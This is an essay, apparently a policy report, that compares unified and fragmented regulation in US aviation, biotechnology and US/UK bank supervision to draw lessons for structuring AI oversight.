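Airlines set up the first air traffic control centres, in Newark, Cleveland and Chicago, with the department's encouragement. Controllers tracked aircraft by moving small weights across maps, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. The government took over the centres in 1936. Local governments ran the airport towers until the Second World War.

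In 1940, President Roosevelt divided the work between two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration directed traffic and certified pilots and aircraft, while the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated fares.

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying under visual rules, which relied on the pilots to see and avoid each other. According to the FAA's history, air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, but little had been done to reduce the risk of such collisions. Neglect of traffic control seems to explain this accident better than the division between agencies does.

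The case for one agency became stronger in the spring of 1958, when civil and military aircraft collided twice. Jet airliners were also about to enter service. According to FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, President Eisenhower asked Congress in June to consolidate the aviation authorities. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after a senator introduced the bill and almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, which was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967.

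Congress could move quickly partly because it was merging layers that already had staff and procedures. A government could likewise start AI layers under separate authorities and merge them later. Merging them internationally would be much harder because every country would have to agree.

The FAA kept gaining duties, including the safety certification of airports in 1970, and did not always have enough staff for them. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, hundreds of companies applied to start flying, and the FAA offices that certified and oversaw airlines focused mainly on them. That probably left less time for checking existing airlines, even though nobody had added a layer.

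### Why another agency investigates accidents

Before 1938, the Commerce Department both regulated aviation and investigated accidents, so its investigators might have to blame their own department. Several well-known people died in crashes, including a US senator in 1935, and critics questioned the department's oversight. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but two years later the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules, took over its work.

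The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over in 1967. At first it was attached to the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in a 1974 law so that it could criticise any agency, including those in its former department.

The NTSB's report on the January 2025 collision near Washington lists the FAA's own decisions first among the causes. Of its 50 recommendations, 33 are for the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). FAA investigators would have found it much harder to criticize their colleagues and superiors this way.

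The NTSB is independent, but it cannot make the FAA act. In 2016 the board recommended training controllers with examples from two earlier midair collisions. The FAA gave some training in 2017 but left out those examples. The board's chair, Homendy, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that investigators found no evidence that the FAA repeated the training. None of the controllers involved in the 2025 accident recognised the name of the method taught in that training.

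AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which week the outside reviewers would examine, whereas an independent investigator could have chosen its own dates. A second authority would add something here that a single one could not easily provide.

### How much the accident record proves

The Washington collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, and the previous major crash of a US passenger airliner was in 2009. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1920s, but regulation is only part of the reason. Jet engines, radar, satellite navigation and flight simulators also made flying safer. The FAA required or paid for some of these improvements, and airlines had their own reasons to adopt others, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. We can't tell from accident totals how much each factor contributed.

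Large accidents are also so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. If a disaster on the scale of the Washington collision had a 5% chance of happening each year, the country would have about a 31% chance of going 23 years without one. Near misses can reveal a danger sooner. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, in the same area as the 2025 accident.

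The US record also leaves out the worst recent failure of FAA oversight. The FAA certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The crashes do not count as US accidents because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

For decades the FAA has appointed people in industry to do some certification work on its behalf. In 2005 it introduced a system that gave manufacturers more authority over this work. The employees who do it represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. Delegation lets a regulator cover more aircraft with fewer staff, but it creates a conflict of interest.

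The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. Two 737 MAXs crashed after false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs. Thin staffing may have contributed, since a larger FAA engineering staff might have asked better questions.

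The evidence of pressure from industry is stronger. A congressional report found that Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also found that Boeing employees representing the FAA had raised important concerns inside the company without keeping the FAA adequately informed. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

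The House report quotes a survey of FAA staff in which 56% of those in the aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The FAA's penalties were also weak. In a 2015 settlement that resolved 13 investigations, Boeing initially paid $12 million, about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit it made over roughly the period of the violations.

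Democratic staff wrote the House report, but staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also found improper influence. They concluded that Boeing had influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even though the FAA was now doing the work itself. The tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, after 346 people had died.

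Industry pressure therefore looks like a larger problem than limited staff, although the lack of staff made the FAA more dependent on Boeing and gave Boeing more opportunities to apply pressure. Extra engineers would have helped only if managers had listened to them. Likewise, hiring more AI testers would do little good if their managers let developers overrule them.

The FAA has since tried delegating more carefully, for checks on finished aircraft rather than on designs. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing for every MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA found that the two reached similar results. In July 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Boeing would again issue all of them.

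By that summer, Boeing could build 47 MAX aircraft a month. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that returning the final checks to Boeing lets inspectors spend more time finding defects earlier in production. An AI regulator could similarly repeat some of a developer's tests before relying on the rest. The method has limits, because Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and checking finished aircraft does not reveal a dangerous design that the regulator has already approved.

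### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Controllers often relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them, even at night.

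The United States is short of air traffic controllers, so understaffing is an obvious possible cause of the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the airport's tower was authorised to have 28 fully certified controllers but had 25 available to work. A year later it was authorised to have 30 but had only 20 available.

On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. About 90 seconds before the collision, that controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. A separate helicopter controller would have reduced that controller's load to seven aircraft and might have warned the helicopter crew earlier.

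But the NTSB found that enough people were on duty to separate the two jobs, including three certified controllers who were on a break. Under the tower's procedures, the jobs should normally have been separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors could combine them, and the supervisor on duty saw no need to separate them. That supervisor had been in the role for more than two hours without a break and was probably less alert as a result. A shortage of controllers does not explain the decision, although better rules on supervisors' breaks might have helped.

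The airport was also under pressure to handle more flights. Airline takeoffs and landings had grown by 68% between 1991 and 2024, and airlines bunched many flights together. In 2023, the regional facility that directs approaching aircraft asked for fewer arrivals per hour. Its manager said the request went no further because it was "too political". It is unclear from that phrase who would have objected, but airlines and members of Congress who used the airport both had an obvious interest in keeping the flights.

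A lack of money may have mattered more than a lack of controllers. The regional facility had gone at least ten years without switching on its system for spacing out arrivals, though it had trained controllers to use it. In February 2025 the project was on hold because of budget constraints. The FAA began limited use that October, which suggests that it could have found the money sooner by giving the system higher priority.

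The NTSB lists an unsustainable arrival rate and airline scheduling among the factors that contributed to the accident, but not a shortage of controllers. The FAA had lowered the tower's grade, and therefore its pay, in 2018, and the tower then lost experienced people, but investigators could not link this directly to the collision.

### Coordination inside one authority

Some of the failures had little to do with staffing or industry pressure. After the near miss in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the helicopter route away from the runway's approach path, but nothing happened. The group later asked the FAA's charting office to mark the area as a collision "hotspot". The office declined because it used that term only for dangers on the ground.

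Both offices belonged to the FAA, but being under one authority had not ensured that one acted on a warning from the other. The Army, which the FAA does not run, also lacked evidence that its helicopters often flew too high. The NTSB concluded that the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, the Army and airlines helped hide the risk. A single AI authority would need its own teams to act on each other's warnings, and would need to share data with military or intelligence agencies that used AI outside its control.

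A unified system can also stop all at once. Chappell (2026) reports in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* that a contractor trying to fix a network problem in November 2026 accidentally caused the FAA to halt departures nationwide. Dividing traffic control among several agencies might not have prevented this, since they could have shared the same network. A backup independent of that network would have been more useful.

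Relying on one employer for scarce specialists creates another weakness. In August 1981, about 12,300 air traffic controllers went on strike, grounding about 35% of daily commercial flights. President Reagan ordered them back to work, and the FAA fired about 11,400 of them. It kept much of the system running with about 3,000 supervisors, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers.

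Controllers remain hard to replace. John (2026), in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*, reports that their median pay is $148,000, but that the FAA can hire only US citizens, while countries such as Australia and Qatar recruit abroad. The EU's AI Office has a similar nationality restriction. Putting all the layers under one authority would not remove that restriction, and moving staff between layers would help only where the work required the same skills.

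## Genetic engineering: one technology divided among three agencies

The United States regulates genetic engineering in nearly the opposite way from aviation. It divided the work among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which mostly apply laws that Congress wrote for other products. Some engineered products passed all three agencies quickly, while others waited more than a decade. The number of agencies explains less of this difference than critics of fragmented regulation might expect.

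### From one set of guidelines to three agencies

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different species. The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, issued guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. These guidelines were a single layer of governance that applied to laboratories. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, although many companies followed them voluntarily. NIH began relaxing them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

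The guidelines worked less well once researchers wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. A federal court blocked the test the following year because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Companies were also preparing to sell engineered crops and medicines, which needed a different kind of review from laboratory experiments.

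The White House proposed a policy in December 1984 and completed it in June 1986 as the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, published by its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 1986). The announcement described biotechnology as a future industrial force as well as a question of safety (Reagan Library, 1986). Because agencies would regulate engineered products under existing laws, the government could extend its oversight from laboratories to farms and food in 18 months, without waiting for Congress. The set-up cost was low because the agencies already had staff, inspectors and legal powers.

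A single crop can fall under all three agencies. *APHIS Requests Comment on Petition to Deregulate Insect-Resistant Soybean* (Bergeson, 2026) reports a recent application to USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The table shows how the agencies divide the review of an insect-resistant crop. It is based on *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), a series of papers by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress.

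| Agency | Law | What it examines in an insect-resistant crop |
|---|---|---|
| APHIS, part of USDA | Plant Protection Act | Whether the crop could harm other plants |
| EPA | Pesticide law | The substance the crop makes to kill insects |
| FDA | Food and drug law | Whether the crop is safe as food and animal feed |

FDA's review is formally voluntary, but developers of nearly every engineered crop have gone through it.

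Fogelman pointed out early on that the agencies' responsibilities overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, and that developers might seek out the most lenient agency. The body meant to coordinate the agencies was weak. Hoffmann (1989) explains that the White House had considered a board with power to supervise them and review their work, but settled on a committee that could only advise.

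### A salmon regulated as a drug

AquaBounty's AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth hormone gene from the Chinook salmon. It reaches market size in about 18 months instead of three years, and needs 20% to 25% less feed, according to SynBioBeta. The company developed it in 1989, and the FDA began its review in 1995.

No law dealt specifically with engineered animals, so FDA treated the added DNA as a drug. In its *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015), FDA approved an animal drug application for a single copy of that DNA at a particular place in the salmon's genome. The salmon was the first engineered animal that the United States approved as human food, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon*.

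| Period | What happened | Main reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | FDA worked out what evidence to require | No established rules for engineered animals |
| 2009–2015 | FDA reviewed the fish and approved it | Scientific review, public consultation and political opposition |
| 2016–2019 | FDA kept the eggs out of the country | Labelling rules, which became another department's job |

The longest delay took place inside one agency. Ron Stotish, AquaBounty's chief executive, says in Alliance for Science's *AquaBounty GMO pioneer* that FDA did not issue its requirements until 2009, 14 years after discussions began. Stotish had an interest in blaming FDA. AquaBounty also needed time for its own studies, but a company can't plan those well until it knows what the regulator requires.

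Politics played a part in the next six years. UC Davis' *Fishy business* (2016) lists efforts in 2011 to ban engineered salmon or stop FDA from regulating it. By the time FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, AquaBounty had spent more than $60 million on the process. The approval allowed the company to raise the fish only in contained tanks in Canada and Panama, as The Scientist's *FDA OKs GM Salmon* reports.

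Divided authority mattered most after the approval. In January 2016 FDA barred imports of the salmon until it had published final labelling guidelines, as Congress had directed. Congress then made USDA responsible for labelling engineered food, so FDA had to wait for USDA's rule. FDA lifted the ban in 2019, allowing AquaBounty to bring eggs to its farm in Indiana. By early 2021 the company was preparing for its first US sales that April, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *GMO salmon two months from introduction* (2021).

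The import ban accounts for about three of the 24 years between 1995 and 2019. Even that delay began with Congress, where Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had pushed for restrictions that she said were necessary to protect the state's fishermen.

Relying on old laws probably caused more delay than dividing the work among agencies. NSCEB reports that the United States is the only country to regulate engineered animals under a drug law. A single biotechnology agency with the same law would still have had to decide what a drug review of a fish should involve. AI regulators could have similar trouble if they extended laws on products or professional services to AI agents without first deciding what evidence developers must provide.

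### A papaya and a mosquito

The Rainbow papaya had to satisfy more agencies than the salmon did, but it got through review much faster. In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya farms, and scientists led by Dennis Gonsalves at Cornell University used a gene from the virus to make a resistant plant. They applied for field trials in 1991. USDA, EPA and FDA all reviewed the papaya in 1996 and 1997, and farmers could plant it commercially in 1998.

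Getting approval was much harder for an engineered mosquito, although usually only one agency was handling it. The insects produce only male offspring, which do not bite, so releasing them can reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread disease. The developer applied to USDA for field trials in 2010, and USDA passed the case to FDA the next year. FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016, and then EPA took over. From 2018 to 2020, EPA considered a new application for trials, which it oversaw from 2021 to 2024. By NSCEB's count, the mosquito has gone 15 years without full approval.

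The comparison suggests that unclear responsibility does more damage than the number of agencies. Three agencies with clearly defined roles can work at the same time. If each review takes two years, all three can finish in two years, instead of the six they would take one after another. When it is unclear which agency is responsible, a developer may also have to redo work for each new agency.

The American system accounts for only part of the mosquito's 15 years. Brazil's review took nine years, from 2011 to the approval of commercial sale in 2020. If such a review takes about nine years under clearer rules, divided authority and everything else peculiar to the United States explain about six. NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* reports that EPA alone approved similar mosquitoes made without genetic engineering in five years. However, EPA may have had fewer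 new questions to resolve about those insects.

These cases are also extreme, and NSCEB chose them to support its argument for reform. USDA's support and an emergency helped speed the papaya through review. Still, the cases suggest it would help to name a lead authority for AI agents that might fall under several, such as one that gives medical advice and also handles patients' payments. Doing this before such agents appear would take little staff time and could prevent a dispute like the one over the mosquito.

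### Forty years of repairs

Most attempts at reform have kept the three agencies. In July 2015 the White House told them to clarify their roles and prepare for future products. IDFA's *White House Releases Update to Biotech Coordinated Framework* describes a draft update that explained existing responsibilities with diagrams, tables and case studies. The final version, which followed in 2017, was a better guide to the system but left the underlying laws unchanged.

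That year the National Academy of Sciences also recommended a single point of entry, so that developers would not have to work out which agencies to approach. Jaffe (2017), in *How Republicans and Democrats could work together to streamline biotech regulations*, thought both parties should be able to support the idea. NSCEB was still recommending it in January 2026.

USDA went further in 2020 with a rule that exempted engineered plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025) reports that the rule followed nearly 15 years of proposals. The rule had exempted at least 99 plants by the time a federal court in California struck it down on 2 December 2024, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024).

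The court found "significant errors" in USDA's justification for the exemptions and in its decision to leave out its powers over harmful weeds. The farming, food safety and environmental groups that sued had argued that USDA was effectively abandoning oversight (Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024)). Decisions made under the rule stayed valid, but USDA had to return to its older procedures. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* shows that the agency restarted them in stages and did not reopen the petition process, the main route to full clearance, until March 2025.

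Better coordination with EPA or FDA would have done little for this rule, since USDA alone took years to write it and lost in court over how it had used its own powers. Overlapping powers did obstruct a related reform. In December 2020, USDA proposed taking over much of the regulation of engineered livestock, but it never finished the rule, partly because it disagreed with FDA about which agency was responsible.

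In April 2025 NSCEB called the system a "patchwork", the same word critics use for AI rules, and counted more than 15 federal offices with some role in it. It proposed a White House coordination office rather than a merger of the agencies. The office would map who does what and run a single entry point, while each agency kept its legal powers. If agencies could not agree, the White House's regulatory review office would decide. In later papers, NSCEB proposed giving animal health to APHIS, food safety to FDA, and engineered insects for pest control to EPA. NSCEB also reports that developers overwhelmingly support the basic framework and object mainly to how it works.

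Thin staffing was a separate problem. Experts told NSCEB that FDA had nine people working on the food safety of engineered plants and microorganisms, and that EPA had six reviewing certain commercial microorganisms. APHIS received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year between 1992 and 2022, then 43 in 2023. Part of that increase may be due to the new kind of review that the 2020 rule introduced.

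Merging these teams would add no staff, but reducing repeated work could free some of their time. NSCEB says regulators spend most of their time on plant traits they have approved before. If that share were 60%, exempting those traits would let reviewers spend two and a half times as long on new ones.

Congress has been slow to act on these ideas. The four members of Congress on the commission introduced a bill to create the coordination office the day after the commission's report appeared, according to Mondaq's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations from NSCEB's Final Report*. But in January 2026 NSCEB was still urging Congress to pass it. Meanwhile, USDA continued to clear plants one at a time, including a blight-tolerant American chestnut in August (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*)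 and a red-flowered marigold in October (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

### Europe's single route

The EU has a more unified procedure for engineered crops, in which one approval can cover the entire market. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks once for the whole EU, the European Commission proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it.

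This has not made approval fast. The EU has long grown only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which it approved in 1998. The developer of another insect-resistant maize, 1507, applied in 2001. Twelve years later an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed to act on the application as the law required. In the United States, by contrast, NSCEB reports that farmers use engineered varieties for more than 90% of their maize, cotton, canola, soybeans and sugar beet.

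The main obstacle in Europe was political disagreement. Governments often failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a crop, which left the decision to a reluctant Commission. Since 2015 each country has also been able to ban an approved crop from its own fields, and more than half have done so. The EU therefore unified the scientific assessment but left many governments able to obstruct approval or planting. A single procedure can reduce paperwork, but it can't settle whether people want the product. If most Europeans don't want these crops, they may even expect their regulators to approve few of them.

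A unified system, however, can change direction for everyone at once. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that allows faster approval of gene-edited plants (Davies 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*). This took about three years from the Commission's proposal in July 2023, compared with nearly 15 years for USDA's rule. The EU also changed the law itself, while USDA had tried to get a similar result by reinterpreting old powers.

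A single national agency would not remove duplication between countries either. NSCEB cites one insect-killing protein that received 162 approvals from regulators in 18 countries and the EU. American farmers often can't plant a crop their own government has cleared until the main importing countries have approved it too. An AI company that sells worldwide would still have to satisfy foreign authorities even if Congress replaced all state AI laws with a single federal law.

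### What overlap costs companies

Individual products can't show what divided authority costs the economy as a whole. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, made the first systematic estimate for US federal agencies. They used the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules, proposals and notices, from 1994 to 2019. A computer program sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, they then calculated:

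fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one agency's share of the words published on the topic. If one agency writes everything, the score is 0. If one writes 75% and another 25%, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or about 0.38. If three agencies write equal shares, the score is 0.67.

Nuclear materials and aviation inspections were among the least fragmented topics, with scores between 0.34 and 0.38, while freedom of information scored about 0.95. These scores measure how many agencies write about a topic, which is only a rough guide to how many agencies a company must obey.

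The researchers next used the share of each company's annual report that dealt with a topic to estimate how much that topic mattered to the company. A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.4 and 40% to one scoring 0.9 would have an exposure of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The published version covers 60,573 observations, each of one company in one year. It compares companies with others in the same industry and with themselves in other years.

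Greater fragmentation was associated with worse results for companies. The estimates below, from the 2022 working paper, are for a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation, which is a typical difference between observations.

| Outcome | Associated change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs as a share of assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
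| Return on assets | Down 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth in the following year | 4.2% slower |
| Asset growth in the following year | 5.7% slower |

These effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between companies, but the sums can be substantial. The working paper's figures imply that the same increase in fragmentation is associated with an increase in overhead costs of about 1% of assets, or roughly $5 million a year for a company with $500 million in assets. Fewer companies also entered industries with more fragmented rules, and small companies were more likely to leave them. The study covers only federal agencies, so it does not measure the compliance costs of state AI laws.

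Contradictory rules did more harm than repeated ones. The link between fragmentation and overhead costs was about a fifth weaker among companies whose main topics were usually covered in documents that agencies wrote jointly. Those topics may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that agencies can reduce the cost of fragmented rules by writing them together. This would be much easier than merging the agencies, and is close to what NSCEB proposes for biotechnology.

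The study controls for company size, the amount of regulation and changes in a company's business, but it is not an experiment. Kalmenovitz and colleagues considered testing what happened after sudden changes in fragmentation, but could not find any that were large enough and in topics important enough to particular companies. A factor they did not measure could therefore explain part of the pattern.

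Even if fragmentation causes all these costs, they do not show that society is worse off, because the study does not count the illnesses, accidents or environmental damage that a second agency might prevent. Suppose dealing with a second agency costs a company $1 million a year, and the agency prevents $3 million a year of harm to other people. The company's accounts would show only the $1 million cost, although society would be $2 million better off.

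Companies facing more fragmented rules spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they didn't know which agency to focus on. If so, dividing authority could benefit the public by making it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. Such capture is a real danger, as Boeing's influence over FAA managers showed. But some overlap may serve officials' careers better than it serves the public. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise.

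## Bank supervision: many agencies in the United States, one in the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom entered the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with nearly opposite systems of bank supervision. The United States divided supervision among several federal agencies and the states, while the United Kingdom gave it to one agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Both systems failed. The US government had to rescue the insurer American International Group (AIG), and the United Kingdom had its first bank run in more than a century.

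Few historical cases allow a closer comparison between one authority and many. The United States and the United Kingdom were both rich, had large financial centres and suffered from the same collapse in American mortgages. But they differed in many other ways, and AIG was a very different company from Northern Rock, the British bank that failed. The comparison is therefore most useful for finding out what went wrong inside each system.

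### Who supervised American banks

An American bank can have a national charter or a state one, and the charter largely determines who supervises it.

| Authority | What it supervised | Number of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Banks with national charters | 1,333 |
| Federal Reserve (the Fed) | State banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System | 826 |
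| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state banks | 4,193 |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings banks, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them | 831 |
| State banking departments | State banks, alongside the Fed or the FDIC | 5,019 |

The number of thrifts comes from the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report* for a pre-crisis year. The other numbers come from American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, published a few years after the crisis. The states also supervised insurers. Even before the crisis, Congress's auditor, GAO, found that financial regulators sometimes had disputes over jurisdiction that could distract them from their main work.

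### How a small savings bank put AIG under the OTS

AIG was the world's largest insurance company, with about $1 trillion in assets. In 1999 the OTS allowed it to open a savings bank, which made the OTS the supervisor of AIG's parent company as well. The savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* (Finn, 2010) gives the OTS's own account.

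The OTS then sought more responsibility. The EU required foreign financial groups to have a home supervisor as good as Europe's own, and after repeated meetings, OTS officials persuaded their European counterparts in January 2007 that the OTS qualified. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* explains that AIG could therefore avoid direct scrutiny by a foreign regulator such as the FSA, which had been warning publicly about the risks of credit derivatives.

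The OTS had about 1,000 employees and supervised 831 thrifts and 470 holding companies. Only one employee specialised in insurance, although the OTS oversaw several large insurers.

The greatest danger was in AIG's Financial Products unit, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap agrees to pay if a loan or bond defaults, much as an insurer would. AIG's contracts required it to hand over collateral if the market fell or rating agencies downgraded AIG. OTS examiners knew about these terms, but C.K. Lee, who ran the team responsible, told ProPublica that "we missed the impact". The collateral AIG had to provide rose from $850 million in June 2007 to $16.5 billion a year later. On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and it could not meet the new demands for collateral. The next day the New York Fed lent it $85 billion, and the government took an 80% stake.

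The *Targeted Review* (2007) by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) covered this unit's risk management between April and July 2007. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the AIG chapter of its final report, found that the OTS judged the risk from the swaps too small to measure and postponed a detailed review, citing limited time and staff. The OTS began that review ten days before AIG asked the Fed for help and finished it more than a month after the rescue.

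The OTS was short of staff, but it also chose where to use the people it had. In June 2007 it took formal action against AIG's savings bank over its mortgage lending, and made AIG set aside $128 million to help borrowers and refund excessive fees. This was useful to people who might have lost their homes. But the savings bank was about a hundredth the size of the unit selling swaps, and its lending could not have brought down AIG.

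Finn argued that Congress had designed the OTS's powers to protect savings banks, not to protect the economy from their parent companies. No agency regulated credit default swaps, and deregulation had barred state insurance supervisors from doing so. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency supervising AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant". The commission accepted that the law had a gap but still blamed the OTS, which had examined the unit and had asked the Europeans to recognise it as the supervisor of the whole group.

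A single American regulator would probably have had more derivatives experts and less doubt about its responsibilities. It might still have missed part of the problem. AIG's insurance subsidiaries lent securities for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage investments, which also lost a great deal of value. State regulators already had clear responsibility for those subsidiaries. New York's regulator had been working with AIG to reduce the risk, but the lending programme was worth $90 billion at its peak, and AIG could not shrink it fast enough.

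### Banks that chose their supervisor

AIG was one of many companies that gained a new supervisor by opening or buying a thrift. General Electric, General Motors and parts of Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers also came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which advertised its efforts to reduce red tape. Banks could also switch supervisors by changing their charters.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed, thought this choice was useful. In testimony quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*, he opposed merging the bank regulators because the threat of losing banks kept each agency from becoming arbitrary or too rigid. His argument has some merit. The company behind the engineered salmon, for example, might have liked another agency to turn to while it waited for the FDA's requirements.

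But the OTS and the OCC got most of their money from fees paid by the companies they supervised, so an agency that annoyed its banks could lose part of its budget. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender. It moved to the OTS in 2007 after the OCC had looked more closely at its property appraisals and the Fed had disapproved of mortgages that let borrowers pay so little that their debts grew. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor".

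Washington Mutual was the OTS's largest thrift, with about $300 billion in assets. That was nearly a fifth of all the thrift assets the agency supervised, so the OTS had a strong reason to keep the bank under its supervision. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate investigation, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its mortgage subsidiary between 2004 and 2008. The agency did not use its powers to force the bank to fix them, and in September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history. More examiners would have made little difference, because the OTS's existing examiners were already finding the problems.

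AI developers have less freedom to choose which US state regulates them, because each state's law can reach them wherever they are based. They may have more choice over who checks them, such as the auditors that Illinois will require or the independent testers proposed in Congress. If developers can pick their own auditor or tester, a strict one could lose customers to a lenient one, much as the OCC lost Countrywide.

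### The FSA and Northern Rock

British banks could not switch supervisors because the FSA was the only one. It had taken over bank supervision from the Bank of England and combined it with the regulation of insurance, securities and other financial business. It had the broad responsibility and market expertise that the OTS lacked.

Northern Rock was also much simpler than AIG. A US embassy cable, published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes how Northern Rock became the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender by relying on short-term borrowing from other banks instead of customers' savings. It lost access to that borrowing in August 2007. In September, it had to ask the Bank of England for help, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

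The FSA's internal auditors examined how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and the agency published a summary in March 2008. They found that too few people had worked on the bank. The supervisors had paid too little attention to how the bank funded itself as markets worsened, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. Their managers had not checked their work properly, and nobody had kept records of some key meetings. The auditors could not fully establish what had happened before a formal review of the bank in February 2006, because the supervisory team had departed from standard practice, according to Pollock (2008) in *FSA's many failings*.

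The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that an FSA panel then decided Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and extended the time between its major reviews from two years to three. The extension itself probably did little harm, because on the old schedule the next review would have been due in about February 2008, five months after the run. The more serious mistake was to treat a fast-growing bank with risky funding as safe, because that left few people watching it between reviews.

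A parliamentary committee had reached a similar conclusion in January 2008. It found that the FSA "did not allocate sufficient resources or time" to the bank, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*. The FSA planned to add 100 staff, for a total of more than 600, and to create a group of specialists for the banks whose failure would do the most damage (Walsh, 2008). An increase of about a fifth suggests that the FSA was somewhat short of supervisors, but it had also assigned Northern Rock too few of the roughly 500 it already employed.

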